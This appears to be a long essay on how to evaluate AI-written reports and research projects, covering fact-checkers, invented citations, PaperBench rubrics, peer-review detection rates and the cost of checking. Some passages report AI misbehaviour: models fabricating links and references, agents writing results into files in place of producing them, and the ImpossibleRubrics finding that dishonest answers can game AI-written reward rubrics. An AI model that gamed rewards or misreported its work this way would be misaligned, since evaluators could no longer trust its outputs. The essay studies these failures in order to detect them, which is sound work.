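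Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and the rest gave background. Among the claims that the annotators could settle, about 22% were wrong in each group. All six AI models that Niwa and colleagues tested as checkers did worse on the direct answers, so a checker's average score overstates how well it does on the claims that matter most.

### FActScore and SAFE

Many automatic checkers follow the steps of *FActScore*, which people first carried out by hand in 2023. Freelancers paid $15 to $25 an hour checked AI-written biographies against Wikipedia, one small fact at a time. Checking a biography of 26 to 41 facts cost about $4, or 10 to 16 minutes of work. Two freelancers checked a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which AI system had written the text.

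An AI model then judged whether each fact was true, using passages from Wikipedia. For each AI writer, at least one version of this checker gave an overall score within two percentage points of the freelancers' score. This is only weak evidence that the checker judged individual facts correctly, because missed errors and false alarms cancel out in the total. When ChatGPT was the checker, its mistakes were mostly accepting unsupported facts.

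In the biographies, citations were also no sign of accuracy. Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. Facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the beginning, so a reader who checks only the opening will overestimate the text's accuracy.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, runs five Google searches for each fact instead of checking it against Wikipedia, and judges the fact from the excerpts in the results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tested a simpler method that runs one search per fact and relies mainly on Wikipedia. The simpler method agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with them less often and cost more than seven times as much.

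### Checkers for long research reports

Biographies are easy to check because a single sentence on a web page often settles a fact, but a claim in a research report may depend on several papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written reports in fields where they had published. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists got 87 of the 143 right, or 60.8%. If they judged all 23 sound claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%.

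The specialists became more accurate when they could see an AI agent's verdict and evidence. In the first round, the agent was right on 40 claims that a specialist had got wrong, and the specialists changed 32 of those verdicts. They kept the right answer on 19 of the 23 claims where only the agent was wrong. Nobody corrected the 16 claims that both the specialist and the agent had got wrong. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%.

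This work took over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim. Huang and colleagues then used the verdicts to test automatic checkers. The table converts their published scores into approximate detection and false-alarm rates, counting every claim without adequate support as wrong.

| Checker | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
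| SAFE | 55.9% | about 80% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | about 25% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | nearly 60% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | about 75% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | about 80% | 8% | Not reported |

The first four checkers ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. SAFE finds most errors only because it also rejects more than half of the correct claims, often when its search finds nothing useful. GPT-Researcher, an AI research tool used here as a checker, accepts any claim that sounds close to what it has read. DeepFact-Eval reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about details. Its scores are probably too high, because the specialists settled some of the "right" answers by reviewing DeepFact-Eval's own verdicts.

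If 30 of a report's 300 claims were wrong, DeepFact-Eval, checking one claim at a time, would flag about 22 of them and about 32 correct claims, at a cost of $348. More than half of the flags would be false. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* reports a similar result for medical answers, where 45% to 51% of the flagged claims were real errors.

Some sentences need more checking than others. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems in which some AI agents search and take notes while others write the report. They drew up to ten sentences per type of agent from each of 20 research tasks, and GPT-5 mini compared each sentence with the material that the agent had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while an agent in one system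 that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.

These figures include missing citations but not errors that an agent copied from a bad source. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 38 of 50 sentences, so the exact rates are uncertain. The gap is still large enough to suggest first reading the sentences that combine several sources.

### Links and references that don't exist

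A program can find many invented sources before a person reads anything. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links that ten AI systems gave in answer to a fixed set of 100 research questions. If a link didn't open, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't open, and 3% to 13% had no archived copy either, so those pages had probably never existed.

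Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research tool had the highest rate of invented links, 13.3%. It gave 113 links per question, so about 15 in each report were invented. OpenAI's research tool gave 41 links per question and invented 3.5% of them. Both are 2025 products, and some links counted as invented may be real, because the archive doesn't hold every real page. When Rao and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro test their own links and replace the bad ones, confirmed broken links fell below 1%. An evaluator can ask for this step before delivery, and then only has to judge whether each page supports the claim, which a link test can't check.

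Invented references also reach the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from about 2.1 million preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from a 10% random sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals. Some real references always fail to match, so they counted only the increase in unmatched references since AI writing tools became common. In August 2025 the increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

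Most affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones. If one reference in a list of 50 is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Journals caught few of the invented references. Of the unmatched references in a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% remained in the published articles.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' study with one in the *Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, which found far fewer cases in the same biomedical archive. The *Lancet* study confirmed 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In Zhao and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about one paper in 70.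 The *Lancet* study confirmed each fabrication individually, but it checked only references with a standard identification number, so it missed fakes without one. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a statistical estimate and may include real works that are hard to find.

Papers accepted at conferences also contain invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) draws on a scan by GPTZero, an AI-detection company, of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero's staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports a search of 17,842 papers from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. A manual check of the suspicious references found about 300 affected papers, or 1.7%.

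Hallucinations may be more common in submitted papers than in accepted ones. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites an investigation that found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of 300 papers sampled from submissions to ICLR 2026, another AI conference. Peer review may not explain the difference, since three to five reviewers read each of the 53 NeurIPS papers and the invented references still got through.

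A reference that a search fails to match is not necessarily invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, found 464 suspicious references in an initial search, and cautious manual checking confirmed 30 of them, in 14 papers, as invented. One of the 30 had the title and venue of a real paper but entirely wrong authors, so a search for the title alone would not have caught it.

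### Important facts left out

A report can mislead by omission even if every claim in it passes a check. *FActScore* gives the example of an AI-written biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. Leaving out a claim that is likely to be wrong tends to raise a score that measures the share of correct claims.

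*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) looks for omissions by comparing a text with documents that should contain all the key information. One of its methods asks a model which facts are missing. *Beyond Precision* found that models are generally much better at making correct claims than at including everything they should, though they cover the most important facts more reliably than the rest.

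Both methods depend on the documents they start from. If the checker searches the web the same way as the AI that wrote the report, it will probably miss the same facts, such as a lawsuit or a failed trial. The evaluator's own list of required points should therefore draw on at least one source that the report doesn't cite, such as a court register or a critic's review. She can test an automatic checker by deleting three important facts from a good report and seeing how many it notices.

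### What checking costs compared with writing

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of writing misleading news articles with AI and of checking their claims with AI. Seven AI models wrote the articles, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the claims by searching the web.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Checking cost ÷ writing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
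| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 cents | 15.48 cents | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 cents | 16.87 cents | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 cents | 20.67 cents | 147 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 cents | 21.60 cents | 169 |
| Average of all articles | 1.45 cents | 17.86 cents | 12.4 |

With the two cheapest models, checking an article cost more than 100 times as much as writing it. The ratio depends mostly on the price of writing, which varied more than 30-fold, while checking always cost between 15 and 22 cents. The writing costs come from the companies' bills. The checking costs are estimated from the number of searches, at 2.5 cents each, and the length of the agent's transcripts.

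These figures are for an agent checking misinformation articles, and having experts check research reports would cost far more. The ratio also compares the cost of two AI systems and doesn't measure people's time. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim, and at that rate checking a report with 300 claims would cost $2,250.

### A 40-page report with 300 claims

Suppose a client receives a 40-page AI-written report that recommends one of three suppliers. The grader saves the final version and lists its 300 factual claims. The recommendation relies on 40 of them. She allows 25 minutes for each of those 40, as in the *DeepFact* study, and assumes ten minutes for each of the 260 routine claims. Checking everything would take 60 hours, so she checks only a sample of the routine claims.

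| Step | Claims | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test every link with a program and open the failures by hand | All 300 | 1 hour |
| Ask both questions about every claim behind the recommendation | 40 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Ask both questions about a random sample of the others | 60 of 260 | 10 hours |
| Compare the report with 15 points she listed beforehand | None | 2 hours |

The work takes just under 30 hours. She finds two errors among the 40 important claims. The AI system corrects them, and she compares the two versions to make sure nothing else has changed. In the sample of 60, one claim is false. Four lack support from their sources, including two that she counts as unsupported because she couldn't open their pages.

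By the exact calculation for a sample of 60 from 260, one false claim gives an upper bound of 18 false claims, and four unsupported ones give an upper bound of 35. But in an earlier test with planted errors, she caught only 70%. Dividing both bounds by 0.7 gives about 26 and 50. She may then sign this statement:

> I checked all 40 claims behind the recommendation and 60 drawn at random from the other 260 in the final version. I found two errors among the 40, and the AI system has corrected them. With 95% confidence for each figure, at most 26 of the other 260 claims were false as of 1 December, and at most 50 lacked support in the source cited. Both figures assume that I miss three errors in ten, as I did in a test. The report covers 14 of the 15 points I listed from the client's request.

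The reviewer can't certify that the 40 important claims are now all correct. If she catches 70% of errors, the two she found suggest there were about three, so one may remain. A colleague who hasn't seen her verdicts could check those 40 claims again in another 17 hours. That would do more to protect the recommendation from errors than spending the same time on another 100 routine claims.

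## Grading a research project that took weeks

A report can cite every source correctly and still rest on a badly designed experiment. When an AI agent has spent days or weeks choosing ideas, running experiments and writing a paper, the evaluator has to judge whether the experiments suited the question and whether the results justify the conclusion. She can't look up the answer to either. She can mark the work against each criterion in a list (a rubric), re-run part of it, or ask an expert to judge the whole.

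| Method | What it requires | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Someone who knows in advance what good work contains | Faults that nobody thought to list |
| Partial re-run | Working code, the data and computing time | A correct calculation that answers the wrong question |
| Expert verdict | A specialist with hours or days to spare | Errors in the code, and many errors in the text |

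### A tree of 8,316 criteria

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) wrote the *PaperBench* rubrics to test whether AI agents can replicate published AI research. The agent receives one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, with clarifications from the paper's authors. It must write its own code without looking at theirs, including one script that runs every experiment. Starace and colleagues then run that script on a fresh machine, which separates results the code produces from numbers the agent wrote into its files beforehand.

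Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors corrected it. This took many tens of hours per paper over several weeks. They started from a broad goal, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions, and split it into smaller ones until an expert who knew the paper could check each in under 15 minutes. The result is a tree whose end points, or leaves, are pass-or-fail criteria. The rubrics range from 69 to 1,963 leaves.

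Every branch has a weight for its importance, and the score of each branch is the weighted average of the branches below it. Suppose a small rubric has three branches: the data (weight 1), the method (weight 3) and the results (weight 2). The submission meets both criteria for the data, so that branch scores 100%. The method has three criteria of weight 1, which the submission meets, and one of weight 2, which it fails, so that branch scores 3/5, or 60%. The submission fails both criteria for the results. Its final score is

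(1 × 100% + 3 × 60% + 2 × 0%) / 6 = 46.7%.

The submission reproduced none of the paper's results and still scored nearly half. Adding up points for each criterion met assumes that each one has some value on its own. If everything else depended on the step covered by the failed method criterion, the work may be worth nothing, even though that criterion accounts for only 20% of the score (2/5 × 3/6).

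The agents' scores differed greatly across PaperBench's three types of criteria. The best agent in the main test ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human scores come from PhD-level researchers and cover only three of the papers, so they aren't directly comparable with the agent's scores.

| Criterion | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best human attempts | Model grader's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code looks correct | 3,674 | 35.4% | 72.4% | 0.72 |
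| The experiment ran | 4,076 | 1.8% | 20.4% | 0.82 |
| The result matches the paper | 566 | 0.7% | 8.9% | 0.94 |

Claude's overall score was 21.0%, nearly all of it for code that looked right but hadn't produced the paper's results. An evaluator who sees only the 21% might think the agent had reproduced a fifth of the research. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores don't describe current agents, but a total score can still mislead an evaluator about what an agent achieved.

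### Who marks the criteria

Grading one submission by hand took an expert tens of hours in early trials. Starace and colleagues therefore built a model grader on OpenAI's o3-mini. For each criterion, it reads the paper, picks the most relevant files from the submission and decides whether the criterion is met. It costs about $66 per submission, while an expert working 12 hours at $100 an hour would cost $1,200.

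The grader agreed with the human mark on 83% of criteria when tested on replications of five papers that people had already marked. Its F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. An average rubric has 416 criteria, so an accuracy of 83% means about 71 wrong marks. Many of these errors cancel out in the total, but the grader was least accurate on whether code looks correct, which is where the agents earned most of their points.

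Cheaper versions of the test lose information. Grading only the code criteria costs about $10, and an agent doesn't need an expensive machine to attempt them. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses part of this version because the full test is slow and expensive. But in one comparison, code-only scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with full-test scores. Starace and colleagues also tried letting the grader judge whole branches at once instead of single leaves. On one submission this cut the cost to a tenth and barely changed the score, but they saw worse results elsewhere and call the method experimental.

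An evaluator who doesn't trust a model grader can grade a random sample of the tree's leaves herself. If she draws each leaf with probability equal to its share of the total weight, the share that pass estimates the score. Sixty draws give a margin of error of at most about 13 percentage points either way, and grading them takes no more than 15 hours if she knows the paper well. She can also use her 60 marks to correct the model grader's marks on the whole tree.

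### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

Spending weeks on a rubric is impractical for most projects, so having an AI model write one is appealing. Some developers already use AI-written rubrics as a *reward signal*, meaning that a model in training gets a higher reward the more criteria its answer meets. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a dishonest answer can score higher than an honest one on these rubrics.

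Some research tasks call for conclusions that the evidence can't support. One provides excerpts from a medical review and requires a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The review found no trials on preventing infection and very weak evidence about hospital patients, so an honest answer has to explain that no such figure exists. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", reasoning that no trials meant no effect. A second model read the rubric and answered 0.0%. A third model, which graded strictly by the rubric, gave this answer 100 out of 100 and the honest answer 36.

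Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 tasks, this happened to 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, the best of 11 models, and to 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, the worst. On 45 especially hard tasks, the models' rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on a careful statement of what the evidence allows were never exploited on those 45. Asking the models to reward faithful use of the evidence in their rubrics helped somewhat, but 22% to 49% of the rubrics by three leading models were still exploited.

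These rates depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept one set of rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the judge. The share of exploited rubrics was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking of rubric writers may be more reliable than the rates, but they did not repeat the ranking with the other two judges.

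The tasks are questions about a few documents, and the attacking model, unlike the agents in PaperBench, could see the rubric. But research projects often end with evidence too weak to support a conclusion. If a rubric gives credit for having "found an improvement", it rewards an agent that claims one even when the evidence doesn't support it. The evaluator should add a criterion for what the agent should report if the evidence is inconclusive. As with a software specification, she can also ask a model for a bad paper that would satisfy the rubric, then revise the rubric so that the paper fails.

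### Two papers that their graders rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6.

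The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. One paper received a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

The first question was whether developers can split a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The request was for a method, evidence about whether the traits are independent, and a test on a behaviour the agent hadn't trained for. The agent's paper attempted all three, so it would probably have scored well on a rubric drawn from the request.

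David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who wrote the review, objected to choices that such a rubric might not have covered. The agent had picked its five main traits by hand, and its results did not extend to ten traits. It had trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, so the model could score well by picking up vocabulary. The agent's own comparison showed that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method of similar capacity, which left little reason to use the new method.

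The second question was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data before the right answers are known. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no useful internal signal exists. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He knew from his own work that those signals fail, but the agent hadn't tested the rest. The agent made the same mistake as the ivermectin rubric, which treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect.

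Nguyen also recognised that the detector the agent recommended was either a copy of one published method or part of another. He couldn't tell which, because the main text and an appendix described different procedures. A careful reader could have found the contradiction, but recognising the published methods required knowledge of the field.

A rubric can also miss good work that nobody expected. Africa found it interesting that training a model on the style of harmful answers did not make it behave harmfully in general, contrary to what he would have expected from earlier research. The request hadn't asked for that result specifically, so a rubric might have given it no extra credit.

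AI reviewers had raised many of the same complaints, including the one about hand-picked traits, while the agents were still working. But they listed the serious faults alongside many trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An evaluator could use an AI reviewer to list objections and pay an expert to say which are fatal. She shouldn't trust the AI reviewer's overall verdict yet. One AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the stricter reviewers would accept a good one.

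### What two cases can show

Two failures in two attempts say little about how often agents succeed. The formula for a clean sample gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the success rate. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. An agent with a 30% success rate would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. The two questions were not a random sample, so even these calculations overstate how much the failures show. Results also vary between attempts. In PaperBench, OpenAI's o1 scored 21%, 0% and 29% on three attempts at the same paper.

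The two cases are better evidence about how agents fail, because Kirgis and colleagues read the logs. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small experiments, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same faults, but that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

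The graders weren't neutral, since they knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. In a side comment, Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. The graders are also co-authors of the study, and some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team published the reviews, so outsiders can judge whether the objections are fair. Objections such as the one about the circular measure don't depend on anyone's preferred method.

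Neutral experts often disagree too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence about a borderline project but more reliable for very bad work, and both graders here were confident.

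### How many errors expert readers find

Medical journals planted errors in manuscripts to test their reviewers long before AI systems wrote papers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper the BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review mentioned two of the eight on average, and 16% mentioned none.

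Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, repeated the test with 607 BMJ reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. They most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

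These detection rates are 25% to 33%. Suppose a reviewer with a detection rate of 29% gives a project a 50% chance of being sound and thinks a flawed one would contain one serious error. If she finds nothing, she should raise her estimate only to about 58%. Three such reviewers would all miss the error 36% of the time if their misses were independent, and more often if they tend to overlook the same things. Africa and Nguyen probably had a higher detection rate, since they had spent months on the questions and knew where the difficulties were, but nobody planted errors to measure it.

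AI reviewers were worse at first. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test made from 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error, so someone checking them would have had to read about 16 flags for each known error.

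Newer models seem to do much better. GPT-5.4 mini found roughly 60% of the errors in Barkallah and colleagues' mathematics papers, but SPOT covers many sciences, so some of the difference may come from the papers.

### Choosing what to re-run

Reading a paper doesn't show whether the code does what the text describes. Re-running the code can show this, but not whether the experiment was worth doing. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents supplied code to reproduce their results, so both papers that the researchers rejected might well have passed a re-run.

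Re-running the whole project is often impractical. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that designed fast data stores for particular machines. Testing one design across settings, such as the number of operations running at once, took about four hours, so the agents' search ran for weeks. At that rate, a machine running non-stop can test about 42 designs a week. The tests used no paid model time, so a faster model wouldn't have shortened them.

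Speed tests also missed the worst faults. One agent spent a $50 budget on a data store that was fast but lost some of the data users had saved. Another fast design contained a data race, an error in which simultaneous operations interfere with each other, and the researchers found it only by inspecting the code by hand. These experiments are preliminary, and the paper mainly proposes future work, but they suggest that an evaluator should re-run correctness tests before speed tests.

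The evaluator should start with the experiment whose failure would invalidate the most important claim in the dependency graph. This is often the comparison with the best existing method. In the personality project, the headline claim failed when the agent gave a rival method the same training budget. If the agent hadn't run that comparison, the evaluator should have run it first. Before re-running anything, she deletes the stored results so that the script can't print them again. She also writes down how large a difference from the reported number would count as a failure.

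Then she changes the *seed*, the number that starts a program's random choices. Running the code with the old seed shows whether the agent reported its numbers honestly, and running it with a new seed tests whether the result was luck. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the agent tried 20 variants of a method, none better than the original. The best of the 20 will still score about 2.8 points above average by chance. When she reruns that variant with a new seed, the gain will on average disappear.

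One fresh run isn't enough to tell whether the gain is real, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Running the old and new methods five times each reduces this to 0.95, so a real gain of 2.8 points would usually be clear. At four hours a run, this takes 40 hours of machine time but very little of the evaluator's time.

If a full rerun is too expensive, the grader can run a reduced version with less data, a smaller model or fewer settings, as long as she keeps the conditions that the conclusion depends on. For example, a test that runs one operation at a time is quick but can't reveal a data race. Some effects appear only at full size, so a failure in the reduced version justifies one full run but not rejecting the project outright.

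The evaluator can make grading easier by setting rules before the project starts. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) instruct their agents to change one variable per experiment, run quick sanity checks before full tests, and record everything in a single report. If each experiment changes only one thing, the evaluator can re-run it without repeating the others, and the quick checks give her a ready-made version that takes little time to run. Zimmer and colleagues still say that a high degree of certainty requires the researcher to review the work rigorously herself.

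Finally, she can re-run a few of the remaining experiments at random, which gives some information about the rest of the project. Suppose the paper reports 40 experiments, and she re-runs the one the conclusion depends on and five of the other 39. If all five come out as reported, she can be 95% confident only that no more than 16 of the 39 would fail, so she has learned little about how reliable the supporting results are. If one of the five fails, she should find out why before accepting anything that uses the same code.

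## Deciding how much checking to pay for

An evaluator can always find another experiment to re-run or another source to open, but at some point the extra checking costs more than the errors it would catch. To find that point, she can start by comparing the cost of checking a model's work with the cost of doing the work herself.

### Checking the work or doing it by hand

Suppose a task takes H hours by hand. The model takes M hours, checking its output takes R hours, and the output is acceptable with probability w. If the evaluator rejects the output, she does the task herself. One try therefore costs, on average,

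M + R + (1 − w)H.

Working by hand from the start costs H, so the try pays only if

w > (M + R)/H.

For a seven-hour task that the model finishes in minutes, M is close to zero, so the threshold is approximately the checking ratio. A one-hour check is worthwhile if the model succeeds more than 14% of the time (1/7), and a six-hour check only if it succeeds more than 86% of the time (6/7). *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, reaches the same conclusion in words. An AI tool that extracts fields from documents is worthwhile even if someone reviews everything, but one that makes judgements isn't if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding.

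The threshold win rate is about 28%, based on the times measured in GDPval. GPT-4o beat the human professional in only 12.5% of comparisons, and Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that an expert who tried it first would work at 0.87 times her normal speed. GPT-5's win rate of 39% is above the threshold, so it produced a small gain.

The result depends on an accurate value for H. Ali and colleagues accept practitioners' recollections for choosing which uses of AI to look into, but want timed comparisons before anyone claims that AI saves time. If a task that people remember as seven hours takes three and a half, the threshold for a one-hour check doubles to 29%. The formula also assumes that she starts again after rejecting an output. If she can repair the draft in half the time it takes to start again, the threshold for a six-hour check on the seven-hour task falls from 86% to 71%.

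She could also ask the model to try again. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, so if one attempt is worthwhile, further attempts are too, and the average cost falls towards (M + R)/w. On that assumption, an expert would work 1.39 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. But models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Suppose a model always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, which is close to what METR found for a GPT-5 agent. Its first attempt succeeds 50% of the time. After a failure, there is a two in three chance that the model can never do the task, so a second attempt succeeds only 17% of the time. That is below GDPval's threshold, so she should do the task herself unless she can tell the model what went wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues expect experts to write better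 prompts and review faster with practice, and both would make a second attempt more worthwhile.

### When a bad output gets through

Checkers also miss bad outputs. If a check misses one with probability m, and each miss costs L hours of work or the equivalent in money, the average cost becomes

M + R + (1 − w)[(1 − m)H + mL].

Suppose the model's work is acceptable 60% of the time and the task takes seven hours by hand. A one-hour check misses 30% of bad outputs, and a three-hour check misses 5%. The table gives the average time in hours.

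| Loss from a missed bad output | Use it unread | Check for 1 hour | Check for 3 hours | Do it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 20 hours | 8.0 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| 50 hours | 20.0 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 100 hours | 40.0 | 15.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 |

As the loss grows, the cheapest choice moves from using the output unread to a short check, then to a long one, and finally to working by hand. A longer check pays if

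extra checking time < (1 − w) × (fall in m) × (L − H).

The last factor is L − H because catching a bad output avoids the loss (L) but leaves her with the work of redoing it (H). Here the two extra hours of checking are worthwhile if a miss would lose her more than 27 hours. With a model that is right 90% of the time, that threshold rises to 87 hours, so a better model justifies less checking as long as she has good evidence that it is better.

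The last column assumes that the expert makes no mistakes in her own work. If one in twenty of her results were bad and went unnoticed, and each bad result meant a loss of 100 hours, the average total for doing the task by hand would be 12 hours, including those losses. The equivalent total for checking the model's work for three hours would be about 9.6 hours.

Patwardhan and colleagues leave this risk out of their estimates, along with the cost of catastrophic mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. Graders called roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs catastrophic, which is at most about 2% of all its outputs. If reviewers missed 30% of those, about one task in 180 would end in a catastrophe. Losing more than about 140 hours to each catastrophe would cancel out the 44 minutes that GPT-5 saves on an average task.

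The same reasoning applies to single claims or figures. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) deals with software that reads fields from financial documents. If a field is right with probability q, checking it costs c, an error costs L, and the field is still wrong after checking with probability r, then checking pays if

q < 1 − r − c/L.

Suppose checking a field takes five minutes and leaves a 1% chance of error. If an error wastes 100 minutes, the evaluator should check every field that is less than 94% likely to be right. If an error wastes ten hours, the cut-off is about 98%. Because errors in some fields waste more time than errors in others, a single confidence threshold would be wrong for some fields. Software that reports its own confidence may also be overconfident.

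Lijo gave his AI reviewer similar numbers, with three minutes to look up one figure and ten hours lost to an error that escaped. Checking all nine figures in a brief took 27 minutes, which saves time on average if the stated error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. When told the rate was 5%, the reviewer checked every figure in 54% of its reviews. It used partial checking too little, though this did little harm on such a short brief.

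### Will there be enough people to check?

These formulas assume that the evaluator can buy as many hours of expert time as she needs. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking capacity will limit how much the economy gains from AI. For every kind of task, they compare the cost of automating it, which falls as computing power grows, with the cost of checking the result. They write the checking cost as

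wage × feedback time / experience.

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn the true outcome, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment in a start-up. Firms automate a task if automating it costs less than the wage. People can afford to check the task if checking costs less than a fixed budget.

Suppose 30% of all tasks are cheap enough for people to check. If automation spreads from 20% of tasks to 90%, at least 60% of all tasks will be automated but too expensive for people to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI for many of these anyway, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the later damage. They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink, because people become experts by doing the routine work that AI is taking over.

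Science shows some signs of this shortage. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites data from a major journal submission system. Invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, and the share that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. He also cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the saved time on checking AI outputs.

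The model treats each task as either affordable to check or not, although an evaluator can often afford to check a random sample. Part of its conclusion is also true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count a check as production once it becomes measurable, as with a unit test. Human checking then covers only what machines can't yet check, and that can shrink quickly.

Other conclusions depend on assumptions that Catalini and colleagues don't test. Their core model holds the wage and the checking budget fixed, though they acknowledge that scarce experts would become more expensive and that liability rules could raise budgets. They also assume that using AI to check AI carries a large penalty because of shared blind spots. Models do share blind spots, but the AI code reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested still caught many bugs that people had missed. The cost of checking a task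 isn't fixed either. Ma argues that part of it depends on how the author presents the work.

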